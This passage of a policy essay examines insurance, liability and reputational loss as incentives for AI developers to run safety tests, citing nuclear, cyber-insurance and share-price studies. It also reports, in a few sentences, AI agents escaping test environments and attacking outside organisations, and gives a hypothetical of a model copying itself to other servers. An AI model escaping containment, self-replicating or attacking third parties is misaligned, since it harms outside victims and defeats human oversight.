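The first row shows why insurance may have to be compulsory. As the last section showed, a developer with only $4 billion in assets skips the tests. It also has no reason to buy $10 billion of cover. If the law required that cover, skipping the tests would raise the developer's premium by $800 million, so it would run them.

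Insurers can do less about the race for market share. If an insurer only charges each client its expected losses, the client faces the same trade-off between safety and speed as before. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in its share-sale filing, warning that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But an insurer doesn't care which of its clients wins the race, so it has no reason to excuse any of them from a basic test.

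Trout then sorts accidents by who gets hurt and how badly. The examples are Trout's own.

| | Customers are harmed | Third parties are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, above $100 million | A coding agent's bug shuts down a major platform | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes |

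Insurance has the most to add in the bottom right corner. Developers already have a reason to fix bad advice, because customers who keep getting it will leave. That pressure is missing when the harm falls on third parties, and a developer in a hurry may give little thought to a disaster that has never happened. About seven months after Trout's paper, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an incident that resembles Trout's example on a smaller scale.

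### Could developers pay $20 billion?

Trout also asks whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout does not offer this figure as an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025, so they could have paid for the disaster. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money, if the disaster had not scared investors away.

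Anthropic has since raised four times the sum in Trout's test in a share sale, though it may spend much of that before it faces a claim. OpenAI is running at a loss, so it probably still depends on its investors.

Trout concludes that a shortage of assets is not the main problem, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. This doubt is a guess about two people, and the conclusion holds only for disasters of about this size. A $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed the net assets of the largest companies in the comparison, and a $20 billion policy would cover 2% of it.

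### When insurance raises care and when it lowers it

People in the insurance industry told Trout that insurers give the few policies above about $100 million far more attention than the rest. Trout also finds that insurers prevent more losses when they specialise in one industry, and especially when they are mutuals, which their policyholders own. Clear and strict liability also helps, because insurers then gain less from skilled lawyers and more from preventing accidents.

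Insurance is more likely to make policyholders less careful when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, because insurers can't adjust premiums in time. Insurers also struggle with criminals who change their methods and with dangers nobody has thought of.

Studies of pollution fit this pattern. Some find that insurance against small, frequent releases led companies to pollute more, while insurance against rare, expensive accidents made them more careful. In a 2011 study, Haitao Yin and colleagues looked at what happened after Michigan closed its public insurance fund for underground fuel tanks and left owners to buy private cover. The fund had charged everyone similar fees, whereas private insurers charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak. Leaks fell by more than 20% relative to places that kept a public fund.

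### Nuclear power

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability and requires it to buy insurance. The owner of a nuclear power plant pays a yearly premium for $500 million of private insurance per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, whoever caused it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that, with 95 reactors, the two layers provide up to $15.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives a total of more than $16 billion, probably because it includes a surcharge for legal costs.

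Owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, in yearly instalments that the American Nuclear Society describes as a deferred premium. Suppose six AI developers shared a $15 billion layer in the same way. Each would owe up to $2.5 billion for a rival's disaster, so each would have good reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the developer that caused the disaster would pay only a sixth of this layer, so it would have less reason to be careful than if it paid for everything.

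Most of the first layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what it finds. It was already insuring the industry in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its inspections did not prevent that accident, though they may have prevented others.

After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant owners feared that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An owner must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. In one case, the institute passed damaging information to the federal regulator, and the plant owner's chief executive lost his job.

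Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself. The owners had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975, yet they set up neither body until after the meltdown. The prospect of having to pay after a disaster was evidently not enough to make them act sooner.

There are reasons for caution in applying this to AI. The mutual covers damage to the owners' own plants and the cost of replacing lost power, while harm to the public falls under Price–Anderson, so members were partly protecting their own property. The federal regulator could also shut a plant down, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to insurance. The shared reputation also gave owners a reason to keep problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two sides to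 settle.

### Cyber insurance

Insurers did much less to prevent hacking. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied American cyber policies and reported in 2019 that premiums depended most on the client's revenue or assets, rather than its security measures. A company that improved its security might therefore save little on its premium.

Then criminals began locking companies' files and demanding ransoms. In 2020 payouts and legal costs on standalone cyber policies reached 73% of premiums, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years, according to the rating agency Fitch. American prices more than doubled in 2021, and insurers started to insist on basic protections such as a second step at login, but only after years of selling cover without requiring them.

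Cyber insurance may also have made it harder to learn from attacks. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, with a colleague, found that insurers often send hacked clients to lawyers, who run the investigation to keep its findings confidential. This can reduce what the client pays in court without making the next attack harder.

AI insurers could repeat these mistakes. With little data on past losses, a new insurer may sell small policies cheaply to win customers and wait to see what goes wrong. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that the consultant Erin Kenneally has warned of this and says standard cyber security measures did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company hopes to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has an interest in persuading them that their current methods fall short.

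### The market in 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Another applies to injuries and damage that a company's products cause, so it could affect developers as well as businesses that use their models.

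By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to use these forms or their own versions, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. A review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force in 49 states by mid-year. These filings show what insurers may exclude, but a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) says that how often they do so will become clear only as clients renew their policies.

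Many older policies don't mention AI, so clients and insurers may disagree about whether those policies cover AI-related losses. American courts tend to read unclear wording in the client's favour, which gives insurers another reason to add exclusions. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, objects that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

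An exclusion reduces moral hazard, because a business that must bear its own losses has more reason to choose a reliable model. It may also press the developer for test results or a promise to pay for any harm. But the business loses an insurer that might have checked the model.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, and some require testing. The German reinsurer Munich Re examines a model before guaranteeing its performance. Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays if an AI tool performs worse than when Armilla assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. AIUC, Trout's employer, certifies AI agents against a standard that requires adversarial testing, and offers insurance alongside the certificate. Trout found that, as of late 2025, such products covered only small and medium accidents involving customers.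 They could make a chatbot more reliable, but they did little about the disasters for which insurance would be most useful.

Frontier developers have disclosed little about their own insurance. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. It also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that it had promised to cover some other parties' losses without a cap (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 1.5% of the damages in Trout's test.

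### Should developers have to buy insurance?

The argument for making insurance compulsory is that the developers who most need it are the least likely to buy it. An overconfident founder sees no need for it, and a start-up that would go bankrupt anyway gains little from it. A developer may also prefer to let its rivals pay for the research and inspections that protect the whole industry.

Trout favours requiring developers to insure only against catastrophic harm to third parties, through a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own. The law would forbid a developer to rely on a captive, an insurer it alone owns, because a captive leaves the risk within the same business. Trout opposes extending the requirement to everyday accidents, where customers already put pressure on developers.

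The premium alone might not change a developer's behavior much. If a $20 billion loss has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in a given year, a fair premium is $200 million, about Anthropic's daily revenue. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the premium is $20 million. A $500 million test that reduced the risk that much would save only $180 million on the premium. To recover its cost, the test would have to reduce the chance of the loss by at least 2.5 percentage points.

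The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more. If developers needed insurance to operate, an insurer could demand the test and effectively shut down any developer that refused to run it. Some legislators want to give the government a similar power to block sales, but here a private company would hold it. An insurer owned by the leading developers might keep out a new competitor by calling it unsafe, or be lenient with its owners. Legislators would at least need to let developers appeal a refusal of cover and let a regulator inspect the insurer.

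Insurers also have no reason to prevent harm that nobody will have to pay for. If courts decide that a developer isn't liable when criminals misuse its model, the developer's insurer will spend little on preventing misuse. Most existing policies exclude acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, so they might not cover some of the disasters that the state AI laws describe. Critics worry that legislators would treat compulsory insurance as a substitute for safety rules. In nuclear power, compulsory insurance worked alongside a strong regulator.

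A government could pay for losses too large for private insurers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme modelled on Price–Anderson, along with licensed organisations that would verify developers' safety. Such a guarantee might persuade insurers to enter the market, but a free or flat-rate one would create its own moral hazard. Governments find it hard to charge more for riskier conduct. The US government has struggled for years to price flood insurance, and its terrorism insurance scheme, which Trout says makes no attempt to price risk, appears to have made insurers less careful.

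Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, would have the insurance pay only after a developer has used up its own assets. The developer would then have as much to lose as it does without insurance, and the insurer would still have a reason to check on it. But victims might have to wait for the developer to go bankrupt before the insurer paid them anything.

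## Loss of reputation

After a safety failure, those who deal with an AI developer learn that it is riskier to deal with than they thought, and they can change their terms without proving anything in court. Insurers can raise premiums, customers may leave or ask for a discount, lenders may want more interest, and engineers may want more pay before they join.

Reputational loss, the R in the compliance condition, is the present value of what all these worse terms cost the developer. Suppose business customers demand discounts that reduce a developer's profit by $100 million a year. If investors require a 10% annual return, the developer is worth $1 billion less if the discounts last forever, but only about $174 million less if customers forget the failure after two years.

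### Measuring the loss from share prices

Nobody outside the company can see all these changes, so economists estimate them from its share price. An event study begins with about a year of ordinary trading, from which the researcher works out how far the shares usually move with the market. The rest of any movement is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

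Here b is how much the shares usually move for each 1% move in the market, and a is how much they usually move when the market does not move.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, b is 1.2 and a is zero. In the three days around the news of a violation, the market falls by 0.5%, so the shares should fall by 0.6%. If they instead fall by 3.6%, the abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $3 billion in market value.

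| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Abnormal fall in value | $3.0 billion |
| Subtract the fine | $0.5 billion |
| Subtract damages to injured people | $0.8 billion |
| Subtract clean-up costs | $0.2 billion |
| Reputational loss | $1.5 billion |

The calculation misses the loss if investors already expected the news, as they did with Facebook's $5 billion penalty. It is also wrong if investors misjudge the fine. If they had expected $1 billion in this example and the company later paid $500 million, the method would count the other $500 million as lost reputation. When a company has falsified its accounts, part of the fall only corrects a share price that was too high. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) subtracts that correction before measuring the reputational loss.

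### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided most of these problems by studying Britain. Between January 2001 and January 2011, British financial regulators normally announced a case only once, after they had set the fine and any compensation. British shareholders also rarely sue, so investors did not have to guess what lawsuits would cost. The regulators made 341 announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues studied the 40 that remained after they dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear, the company had changed hands or other news could have moved the price.

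In 26 of these cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage policies. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example as a bank with weak checks against money laundering. The table gives average results over three days, as a percentage of the company's market value.

| Who was harmed | Share-price reaction | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
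|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | None (a gain of 0.43%) |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine. When the victims were customers or investors, it was nearly 18 times the fine, or about seven times the fine and compensation together. When the victims were third parties, there was no measurable reputational loss, even though the fines were larger.

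Savers who learn that a bank cheated other savers have reason to fear being next, while those who learn that it handled a criminal's money may be disgusted but have no reason to expect worse treatment. The small gain in the third-party cases could easily be chance. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may also have been relieved that the regulator had found nothing that hurt customers.

Companies that had clearly profited from misconduct, for example by mis-selling, lost no more than companies that had harmed customers or investors in less profitable ways. This suggests that the loss was not simply profit the companies could no longer make from the misconduct. The size of the fine did not predict the reputational loss. A regulator whose fines are capped at $1 million may therefore still hurt a company by announcing what it found, provided the finding worries the people who deal with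 that company.

Fourteen cases are too few to prove that third-party harm costs a company nothing, and by the usual statistical standard the result is compatible with a loss of more than 1% of its value. The difference between the two groups was still too large to attribute to chance.

Pollution, which mostly harms neighbours rather than customers, provides a bigger sample. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost value when news of a violation broke, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Over two days, the first report of an allegation cut a company's value by 1.69% on average, and an announcement of formal charges cut it by 1.58%.

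In the 148 cases where Karpoff and colleagues knew the penalties, fines or damages averaged $13.2 million, and the cost of cleaning up or complying with the law averaged $93.6 million. Together these legal costs came to 2.26% of the company's value, more than the average fall in value of 0.62%, presumably because investors had already expected some of them. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss looked like lost reputation, but that amount was too small to distinguish from zero. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages had lost more value when the news broke, so shareholders seem to have feared penalties from courts and regulators rather than the loss of customers. For fraud against a company's trading partners, by contrast, Karpoff and Lott had earlier attributed more than 90% of the cost to lost reputation.

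In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated an earlier analysis on its original period and on newer data, and again found no significant reputational loss in either period. Legal penalties, the only sanction that worked on polluters, had risen in dollars but become weaker because they had shrunk relative to the companies' value.

Social media and ethical investing might have changed this since. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) studied 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents at American listed companies from 2007 to 2020. Share prices fell by only 0.08% to 0.12% on average, including the effect of any fines investors expected. Environmental news had a detectable effect only when the incident was severe. The most extreme case the paper mentions is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant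 in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 3,000 people immediately. Union Carbide's shares lost 31.5%, but investors must have expected enormous damages, so even that fall is weak evidence of a loss of reputation.

### What this means for an AI disaster

The disasters that AI safety laws describe would mostly hurt third parties. If investors treat AI developers as they treated British banks and American polluters, the threat of reputational loss will be least effective at preventing these disasters, which legislators fear most.

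The difference could be very large for a valuable company. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, judging by the value of its co-founders' stakes. A loss of 2.31%, the average when British companies harmed customers or investors, would cost it almost $40 billion, about 19 times the 3% fine in the worked example. A loss of that size would deter a developer from skipping a test even if skipping it were worth $500 million and the chance of exposure were only 1.3%. If only outsiders were at risk, the reputational loss might be zero, and the fine alone would again need a 25% chance of detection to deter the developer. The $40 billion estimate is probably too high, because larger companies in the British sample lost a smaller share of their value.

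Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude in *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a VoxEU summary of their study, that penalties should be much greater for harm to third parties. California, New York and Illinois have instead put low caps on fines in laws about dangers to the public.

Harm to an outsider may still worry an AI developer's customers more than it worries a bank's. A saver learns little about their own account from a money-laundering case, but a developer sells its customers the same kind of model that caused the harm. If an agent escapes a developer's test and attacks a stranger's servers, a hospital may reasonably ask whether to give that agent access to its patient records, and the developer could lose business.

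A customer such as a hospital can punish a developer by leaving only if it can switch to a safer one. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outside organisations, so a customer alarmed by one company could not simply switch to the other. If a disaster made people distrust every AI model, the whole industry would share the loss, and the company that caused it would bear only part.

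A developer that falsely says it has run a safety test can harm investors who buy its shares because of that claim, even if the missing test endangers only outsiders. Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated that for every dollar by which a company had inflated its value through false accounts, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Lost reputation accounted for $2.71 of the extra loss, and expected legal penalties for $0.36. Lies about safety tests may cost less than lies about profits, since investors care more about profits. But investors who catch a company lying about safety tests will probably also trust it less about profits, whether or not anyone brings a securities suit.

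### Share prices after AI failures and cyberattacks

Direct evidence about frontier developers is scarce. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, and Anthropic's began trading only in November 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed but earns most of its money from other businesses. In February 2023 its shares fell by almost 8% in a day, wiping out about $100 billion in market value, after an advertisement showed Google's new chatbot making a harmless factual error about a telescope. Investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which was about to add a chatbot to its search engine.

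Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a much larger average loss of 21.04% after AI incidents at five American financial companies. That is two-thirds of what Union Carbide lost after Bhopal, so ordinary AI incidents are unlikely to have caused all of it. In such a small sample, unrelated bad news at one company can dominate the average. Their estimate for the rest of the financial industry, a fall of 0.13% over three days, is closer to what other research has found.

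In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) examined 167 cyber incidents at 73 North American companies from 2012 to 2022. Over three days, the companies' shares fell by 0.7% to 0.9% more than expected. Earlier studies found falls of about the same size and generally treated them as statistically significant.

Share prices swing more when there is news, and similar companies' shares tend to move together, so the 167 incidents contain less independent information than 167 unrelated incidents would. The usual test assumes that a company's shares are no more volatile than normal after an attack and that different companies' abnormal returns are unrelated. Once Celeny and colleagues corrected for both assumptions, the average fall was no longer distinguishable from chance.

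Data breaches were a partial exception, with an average loss of about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. This fits the British results, since a breach often exposes customers' information. But Celeny and colleagues compared ten types of incident, so one may look significant by chance.

Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) found in *Hacking corporate reputations* that share prices fell by 1% to 1.5% after data breaches and after 2,700 other damaging events. They also looked for the changes in behaviour that are supposed to cause such falls. Surveys showed that consumers thought less of a company's brands after a breach, and more customers left after the other events. This is better evidence of lost reputation than a fall in share price alone, because it shows people changing how they deal with the company.

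Investors can react only to harms they hear about. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the material risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the SEC. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report.

Companies also disclose risks to customers more often than risks to outsiders. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. When Google's chatbot told a student to die, Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk. When changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, neither Alphabet's previous report nor its next one mentioned that type of risk.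 Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study in which share prices reacted less when the company had already disclosed the risk. A long list of warnings like Anthropic's may therefore limit the damage to a company's reputation as well as help it in court.

### Voluntary promises and public rankings

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made the White House eight promises about AI, including to let outsiders test their models and to protect model weights. The promises carried no fines, so a company that broke one risked little beyond its reputation.

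*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored companies on 30 yes-or-no questions about their promises, using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after OpenAI, scored lowest, at 13.3%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

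A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Most of the promises did not oblige companies to publish anything. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed the companies' conduct, because nobody measured it beforehand. But if customers and journalists can't tell whether a company has broken a promise, they can't punish it for doing so. Wang and colleagues recommend making the promises more precise and requiring companies to publish evidence that outsiders can check.

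The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies school grades to make them easier to compare. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded nine companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points out of 4), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades combine evidence about risk testing with judgments about governance and openness, so they don't measure how safe a particular model is.

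Companies have reacted to the index selectively, if at all. In the December 2025 edition, every company got a D or an F for its plans to control AI more capable than people (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, the highest grade for this was a C−, and most companies still had a D or lower. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute doesn't claim that its earlier grades caused any of these changes.

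Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four best-known developers in the index, had each made some promise to pause if their models approached certain dangers. According to the panel, all four weakened or dropped those promises in the same period, and some now make a pause depend on what their rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

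Anthropic kept the top grade after weakening its promise, and its revenue kept growing quickly. Revenue might have grown faster if Anthropic had not weakened the promise, but customers evidently did not leave in large numbers. The panel also noticed that five developers published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and the deadlines are a more likely reason for this than the grades.

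Another ranking, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. Between its first edition in October 2023 and its second in May 2024, the average score rose by 21 points, to 58 out of 100, partly because developers supplied information they had not published before. In 2025 the average fell to 40, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The researchers had changed the criteria, so the 2024 and 2025 scores are not strictly comparable.

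*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* places the large developers in the middle of its ranking and suggests that they avoid embarrassment but have little reason to excel. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses did considerably better. The four business suppliers averaged around five times as many points as the other nine developers for disclosing what goes into building a model, such as data and computing power. Business customers often have lawyers and security staff who ask about such things before signing a contract, so they may be better than consumers at making reputation count. Even so, a company can score well for openness while disclosing that it ran few tests.

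### Changes in conduct and changes in publicity

A company with a damaged reputation can fix the problem or improve its image. Akey and colleagues found that companies do both after a data breach. The companies improved their computer security, and when the breach exposed employees' records, they raised pay by up to $1,200 per worker. They also gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years and donated more to politicians, especially if the companies had large government contracts. The charitable donations improved their social responsibility scores but did not help the people whose data the hackers had taken.

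The clearest way to check whether bad publicity led developers to improve a product is to repeat the audit that caused it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's program misclassified about 21% of darker-skinned women, and IBM's about 35%. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested new versions, the error rates had fallen to about 2% and 17%. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, got 31% wrong. This comparison makes it likely that the exposure caused the improvement, though the companies may have worked hardest on the kind of photographs they knew the researchers would use. Better accuracy also made the programs easier to sell, and developers have no such incentive to delay a release, which only costs them money.

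How a developer responds to public criticism depends heavily on what it must give up to fix the problem, as an episode at OpenAI in May 2024 shows. Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed. Within about a week, the company told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the promise. OpenAI gave up little by doing this, while keeping the terms would have made it harder to hire.

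That same month, both leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling future, more capable AI resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and Fortune reported that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team and created a safety committee on its board. Outsiders could see the new committee, but they could not see how much computing power went to safety research. Honouring the original promise would also have cost far more than releasing people from a contract. (Meta has not followed OpenAI on criticism by former staff. The Future of Life Institute reports that it still enforces a non-disparagement agreement.)

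Google published a safety report more promptly after public criticism, but it did not admit fault. It released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without the safety report that critics said it had promised to governments. A short report followed about three weeks later, and details of tests for dangerous abilities came only at the end of April. Protesters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office, and 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its word. Google insisted that it was keeping its commitments. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety report within days. By then it had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the protests may not have caused the change. Publishing a report sooner also changes only when the public gets the information, unless the company tests earlier or more thoroughly as well.

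Employees can put more pressure on a developer than most customers can, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it kept until February 2025. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government, and it kept that contract. By then either pressure from staff worried Google less or it stood to gain more from working with governments.

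Employees do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated him within five days. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion and depended on its survival. Like other shareholders, employees who own shares lose money when a developer holds back a profitable model.

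Customers briefly organised a boycott of ChatGPT in 2026. At the end of February, hours after the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic for refusing some military uses, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. People posted instructions for cancelling ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans but kept the contract. The public can read the new wording but can't check how the military uses the models. Keeping a safety limit won Anthropic customers but lost it government business.

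xAI changed its product only under heavier pressure. In January 2026 users of its chatbot, Grok, were turning photographs of real women and children into sexualised images and posting them on X. The victims were often not customers at all. X first limited image-making on the site to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but also made them a benefit of paying. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. Only then did X announce that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Disgust had been widespread for days before that, so the threat of losing whole markets probably mattered more.

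OpenAI denied the Midas Project's accusation about missing risk tiers. Disclosure works better when it reaches people who can act on it. American mines' safety records were already on a government website when a 2010 law made listed companies repeat them in their financial reports. Injuries at those companies' mines then fell by about 13% compared with other mines, according to a study by Hans Christensen and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. Output per worker also fell slightly, which suggests that the companies had changed how they worked. The reports contained nothing new, but executives now had to show the safety records to investors. A law could likewise make a listed AI developer include the findings of its safety audit in its annual report.
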